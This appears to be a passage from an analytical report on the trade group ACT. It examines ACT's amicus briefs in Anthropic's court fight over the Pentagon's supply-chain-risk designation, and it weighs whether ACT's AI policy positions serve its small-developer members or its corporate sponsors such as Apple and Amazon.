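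ACT wants contractors to be able to inspect government data, in a limited and secure way, to check that an agency is using a model only as the contract allows. This would give contractors considerably more power, and agencies with sensitive data would probably resist. But without some such right, a company that restricts how the government may use its product has little way of knowing whether the government complies. A dispute over such restrictions has already reached the courts.

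### ACT's briefs for Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied the Department of War on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then demanded the right to use Anthropic's technology for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he designated the company a supply chain risk.

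Such a designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier's products from government contracts. The government had never before applied one to an American company, according to Judge Rita Lin's March 26 opinion, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, one before Lin in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

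ACT supported Anthropic in both courts in March. In an ACT release, Reed asked what a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic meant. ACT filed again in Washington on April 22 and in San Francisco on June 11, stating in the briefs that only ACT and its counsel had funded them. It endorsed Anthropic's free-speech argument but focused on the practical consequences for small companies.

#### The missing consultation

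In its April brief, ACT (2026) argued that Hegseth had ignored legal requirements for consultation and analysis. It contrasted the designation with the treatment of a communications equipment maker that Congress singled out in 2018. Agencies held several rounds of public comment on that company over the following years, which gave businesses time to find replacements and ask questions.

The comparison shows that a slower process is possible, but not that the law required one for Anthropic. Under the statute in the San Francisco case, the secretary must consult officials within the government, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress, but need not seek public comment. Lin found that the department had probably failed to meet the statute's requirements. Its letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. The regulations assign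 the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, an official who had led many of the negotiations with Anthropic.

#### The 800 dependencies

ACT gives the example of a defense contractor whose developer uses more than 800 open-source dependencies, the ready-made packages of code on which a program relies. The developer cannot tell which maintainers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write or debug their packages, because Claude's code is plain text like human-written code and nothing in the finished product identifies its source. If the ban covered such code, the contractor could break it without knowing.

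This is a convincing objection to a ban on everything made with Claude's help, but it is less clear that the government imposed such a ban. At a hearing on March 24, the department's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's statement about commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and that the designation in that case would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code to write software for a national security system. If a contractor may do that, it is very unlikely to get in trouble because a stranger used Claude on one of its 800 packages.

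ACT repeated the example in its April brief in the other case without mentioning either concession. In the June brief, ACT (2026) acknowledged only the first. Still, the uncertainty did harm. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the department refused to accept a court order against enforcing Hegseth's statement. A small supplier that depends on one military customer might sensibly stop using Claude rather than rely on a lawyer's answer at a hearing.

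#### Did the judge rely on ACT?

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, and ACT later wrote that she did so while "repeatedly citing ACT's brief in justifying her ruling". The opinion never names ACT, but it makes three citations to a brief whose content and wording match ACT's. The first supports a description of how customers use Claude. The second concerns small developers' uncertainty about Claude Code and open-source libraries. The third, in the discussion of the public interest, concerns those developers' vulnerability to sudden changes in government procedure.

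"Repeatedly" is therefore accurate, but ACT makes its brief sound more important than it was. Two of the three citations are in the factual background. Lin did not cite the brief directly in her analysis of free speech, due process or the limits of the statute, which decided whether Anthropic was likely to win. A group of larger industrial trade associations also raised similar concerns about products that already contained Claude's code, and Microsoft filed a brief as well.

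#### The rulings so far

Lin's injunction still allowed the military to switch from Claude to other AI providers by lawful means, as her accompanying order noted (Lin, 2026). The government gave notice of an appeal on April 2, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic again, after the full argument that ACT's June brief had addressed. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticizing it, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

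Anthropic has done worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while the case continued. ACT's post attributes this ruling to a "District Court in D.C.", but the D.C. Circuit is an appeals court, one level above Lin's. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In March, Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic could shut down a model already running on the military's systems.

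The D.C. Circuit's decision is also a setback for ACT's argument about process. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes it as upholding an immediate blacklisting on urgent national security grounds, which leaves little room for the long public consultation ACT wanted. On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, so the second designation remained in force even though Lin had struck down the first.

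## Who funds ACT, and do its AI positions follow its funders?

Nearly all of ACT's general income comes from sponsors. The funding statements in its Anthropic briefs cover only the cost of those briefs, not this income. Apple supplied more than half of the sponsorship money in 2020, and ACT named Amazon as a sponsor in 2025. Many of ACT's AI positions would help these companies, although small developers would often benefit too.

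### Apple's share

In September 2022, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Flexes Muscle as Quiet Power Behind App Group* reported that Apple supplied the "vast majority" of ACT's funding. Four former employees, who asked not to be named, said Apple also played a dominant role in shaping ACT's positions. ACT confirmed only that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. The former employees put the share much higher, according to Apple World Today.

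ACT's executives told Bloomberg that they consider the views of Apple, their largest funder, but do not take direction from it. Karen Groppe, who then ran ACT's communications, told Gizmodo that members had driven the agenda since 1998. Apple did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. By ACT's own account, Apple has some influence, and the dispute is over how much. The former employees' account is the best evidence from inside the group, but it is anonymous and was published two months before ChatGPT's release, so it is little help in judging ACT's recent work on AI.

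Groppe also said ACT would not discuss more recent finances until the IRS released its tax returns. The returns are now public, but they do not name donors. ACT's revenue grew from $4.4 million in 2018 to $9.4 million in 2020 and $15.5 million in 2024, according to Siviq. If Apple gave exactly half of ACT's contributions in 2020, its share would have fallen to about 31 percent by 2024 if its payments stayed flat, or risen to about 69 percent if it paid for all the growth.

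On its 2024 tax return, ACT classified $14.2 million, or 92 percent of its revenue, as membership dues. ACT does not charge its small-business members, so this money presumably came from sponsors. ACT also listed three voting board members, none of them independent under tax rules that generally don't count paid directors as independent. It reported that members do not elect the board. Small companies therefore have no formal control over ACT's agenda. Nothing in the return indicates that Apple has formal control either, so its leverage would come from its ability to stop funding ACT.

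### Other sponsors

In fall 2025, ACT's membership page named Amazon, Apple, Continental, Intel, Verisign and Verizon as sponsors, according to ip fray's *Apple/Google/Amazon lobbying front takes astroturfing to new level of deception* (2025). Google was not on the list, though ip fray says ACT had named it earlier that year. ip fray infers that Google was still a sponsor because ACT kept filing briefs on its side. That is weak evidence, because ACT has opposed breaking up software platforms since the Microsoft case. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, but their investments do not show why ACT supported Anthropic in court.

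ip fray has its own angle, since it covers patent disputes in which ACT takes a side. It published the article while ACT was trying to join a European standards body, and it urged the body to be careful about giving ACT a vote.

The article also accuses ACT of inflating its membership. ACT claims about 5,000 member companies, but its entry in the EU's lobbying register listed 488, a gap that needs an explanation. ip fray then had a chatbot check the list and found only 95 companies with apps in the main app stores. Even if that count is right, it is a poor test, because many of the others build apps for clients and are also the kind of small software company ACT says it represents.

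### The critics

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, called ACT "Apple's fake 'small app developer' lobby" in a 2022 tweet quoted in The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group*. Epic has sued Apple and Google over their app stores and would keep more of its revenue if their commissions fell. ip fray considers the Coalition for App Fairness a more genuine representative of app makers, but large companies, including Epic, back that group too. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust laws, told Gizmodo that ACT was an "astroturf lobbying group", meaning a corporate campaign disguised as a grassroots one.

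ACT has a reasonable answer to Epic. In *Brief of ACT* (2025), which supported Google against Epic at the Supreme Court, ACT said that about 84 percent of apps in Google's store pay no commission. Another 15 percent pay a 15 percent rate, and fewer than 1 percent, including Epic's, pay 30 percent. On these figures, most developers would gain nothing directly from lower commissions. But ACT also claimed, without citing a source, that "hundreds of thousands" of developers vocally objected to the court order Epic had won.

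Supporters of the Open App Markets Act see the interests of small developers differently. Senator Lee argued that the platforms charge excessive fees to stifle competition, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal, Lee, Klobuchar, and Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Bill*, from Senator Blackburn's office.

ACT declared in the same brief that nobody except ACT, "its members, or its counsel" had contributed money intended for the brief. Such funding statements reveal little, because a company could pay half of ACT's annual budget without having to be named in one, provided it did not give the money for that brief.

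### ACT's AI positions compared with its sponsors' interests

If ACT simply served its sponsors, it would side with them even when small developers would lose. The table compares the two groups' interests on each AI issue.

| Issue | ACT's position | Sponsors' interest | Small developers' interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms' AI investments | Less antitrust scrutiny | Amazon can invest freely | Cheaper tools, but a risk of dependence |
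| Mergers | Faster, more lenient review | Easier to buy startups | Founders gain, rivals may lose |
| Standard-essential patents | Limits on royalties and court bans | Lower costs for Apple and other device makers | Some benefit for device makers, little for app makers |
| App Store Accountability Act | Keep it out of an AI package | Apple avoids new duties | Less compliance work |
| AI exports | Make room for small firms | Little to lose | Access to foreign customers |
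| Open-source AI in government contracts | Exempt developers that do not host services | Little direct gain | More free models to build on |

### Large companies' AI investments

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission began studying large companies' investments and partnerships in generative AI. In his Senate testimony that year, Reed said the study showed an intent to interfere with small businesses' dealings with their largest partners. He also defended Amazon, Microsoft and Google's move from cloud computing into AI models, comparing them to carmakers that use their factories and suppliers to build self-driving cars.

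Small companies benefit when Amazon or Google spends billions on tools that small companies can rent. But a startup that trains its own model may have to rent computing power from a cloud company that sells a competing one. A government study could help the startup find out whether the cloud company favors its own model. Reed's evidence of healthy competition included a survey in which 83 percent of businesses using large language models used at least three. That shows customers have a choice of models, but several models can run on the same company's cloud.

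ACT's opposition to even a study is therefore hard to justify by small developers' interests alone. That opposition fits Amazon's and Google's interests better than Apple's, but it is unclear whether Amazon was already sponsoring ACT in 2024.

In a February 2025 letter, ACT (2025) urged the new administration not to presume that AI investments are anticompetitive. It also endorsed Abigail Slater to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, where she would take over monopoly cases against Apple and Google. She is not an obvious choice for a group that serves those companies, though trade associations often seek good relations with nominees who are likely to be confirmed.

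ACT developed its argument in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (2025), a paper it released at a Capitol Hill briefing that June. The paper defends three large companies by name:

- Google, against Justice Department proposals that it sell the Chrome browser, share search data with competitors and give notice of AI investments
- Amazon, against a Federal Trade Commission case over its delivery and pricing rules for sellers
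- Apple, against the European competition law that ACT blames for the delay of Apple Intelligence

ACT also praises Amazon's stake in Anthropic, arguing that it gives the smaller company discounted computing power and puts pressure on prices for AI models.

Some of ACT's antitrust arguments have little to do with AI. ACT says the Amazon case threatens marketplaces that AI developers need, but an AI app does not need to be shipped. ACT's evidence of competition is also weaker than it looks. It cites Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Grok as proof that OpenAI and Anthropic face "a swarm of open-source challengers", but three of these five model families come from Meta, Google and Microsoft. ACT also describes large datasets as a key input for language models and calls Google one of the few credible competitors in the market for them. If so, a small AI company might well want the search data that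 the Justice Department proposed to make Google share.

### Mergers

ACT's case for faster merger reviews is better grounded in small companies' interests. ACT says in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) that acquisitions account for more than 90 percent of exits by venture-backed startups. If investors doubt that a startup can find a buyer, they have less reason to fund it. ACT wants the government to withdraw its 2023 merger guidelines and Congress to set deadlines for reviews. Founders and large buyers would gain, but small companies that compete with an acquired startup or depend on its product could lose.

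ACT's evidence is mostly about large deals. It reports that significant merger investigations averaged 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months in 2011–2016. One case study is the failed $2.35 billion purchase of AccuLynx, a software company. But most small startups sell for much less, and deals below roughly $130 million generally do not have to be reported to the government in advance. Reviews have also become faster, with the average in the first half of 2026 more than two months shorter than in 2025, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026).

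ACT's objection to a European proposal matches its sponsors' interests more closely. The European Commission's draft guidelines would make some startup acquisitions easier to approve, but not when the buyer is a "gatekeeper", a large platform subject to special competition rules, such as Apple, Amazon or Google. ACT wants gatekeepers to have the same easier approval as other buyers. Founders might want that too, since these companies can pay the most, but the exclusion also protects small companies that compete with gatekeepers.

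### Patents

ACT's position on standard-essential patents is the critics' clearest evidence that it follows its funders. Reed's 2024 testimony includes a long section on these patents, even though the hearing was on privacy and AI. Reed wanted patent holders to license any company that asks, at a price based on the invention rather than the whole device. He also wanted courts to block products only in rare cases. Apple, which pays royalties on many devices, has long argued for similar limits.

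The benefit to ACT's members is less obvious. ip fray points out that an app maker has no need to license 5G patents, because the phone already contains the technology. Small makers of connected devices might need licenses, and ACT represents some of them, but Reed's section on patents names no small company that a patent holder has pursued. The section relates to AI mainly because AI products will also rely on technical standards. ACT raised the same patents in its letter about Slater and in its comments on AI exports.

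### The App Store Accountability Act

In *The Fly in the AI Package Ointment* (2026), ACT calls the App Store Accountability Act a "poison pill" for a package of AI legislation. Apple has opposed similar laws. ACT calls the bill "a product of Meta", whose social networks would benefit if app stores had to check users' ages.

Small developers also have good reasons to oppose the bill. It would cover a scheduling assistant as well as a social network. Developers would have to receive and track users' ages, and a developer who learns that a user is under 13 can take on duties under federal children's privacy law. A two-person company could therefore need legal advice about a product it never meant for children. ACT suggests narrower rules for AI companion chatbots, where the risk to children is more direct.

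ACT's claim that the bill would help China is much weaker. ACT says Chinese competitors would face no such constraints, but a Chinese app in an American app store would presumably have to follow the same rules. ACT also calls the burden on small businesses "catastrophic" without estimating the cost. Still, Apple and small developers plausibly want the same thing on this issue, so ACT's position is little evidence of which one it serves.

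### Exports and open-source developers

The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. In *Comments of ACT* (2025), ACT asked the department not to design the program "solely around" hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. It wanted small companies to be able to supply one part of a package, such as a medical application or a security tool, without owning the rest. It also asked for simpler paperwork and help finding customers.

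This would be useful to small exporters, and Amazon would have had little reason to ask for it. But it would do Amazon little harm, because a group of small companies would still need a cloud provider. In the same comments, ACT asked the government to oppose foreign competition rules for app stores, and that opposition would help Apple and Google directly.

ACT's comments on government contracts give less support to the charge that its positions follow its funders. Its proposed exemption for open-source developers would mainly help volunteers and small companies that do not host services, rather than the large cloud providers. ACT's objection to exempting popular chatbots from the contract terms could also work against Google, which sells one.

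### What would prove direction?

Even close agreement between ACT and Apple would not prove that Apple directs ACT. Apple might fund the group because it already agrees with Apple, or the two might reach the same position for different reasons. According to its own list of filings, ACT backed Apple in a Supreme Court case over app prices in August 2018, when ACT's revenue was less than a third of what it is now. Revenue growth since then cannot explain that position, although Apple may already have been an important sponsor.

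Internal documents would be much better evidence. A sponsorship contract might tie payments to particular campaigns, or emails might show Apple editing a draft or persuading ACT to drop a position its members supported. Records of how ACT consults its members could support ACT's side. The lobbying disclosure rules are of limited help, because a company that pays but takes no part in the planning does not have to be named in the filings.

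Another test is whether ACT's positions changed when its sponsors did. An old, undated sponsor list in App Developer Magazine includes Facebook, now Meta, whose app store bill ACT attacks today. If ACT's positions on children's safety or privacy shifted soon after Facebook stopped paying, that would suggest sponsors influence them, while no change would make ACT's claim of independence more credible.

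It would also help to know whether ACT has ever opposed Apple on something that matters to Apple's business. Commissions are the obvious example, because even a small cut would benefit the developers who pay them. ip fray says ACT has never asked Apple or Google to lower them.
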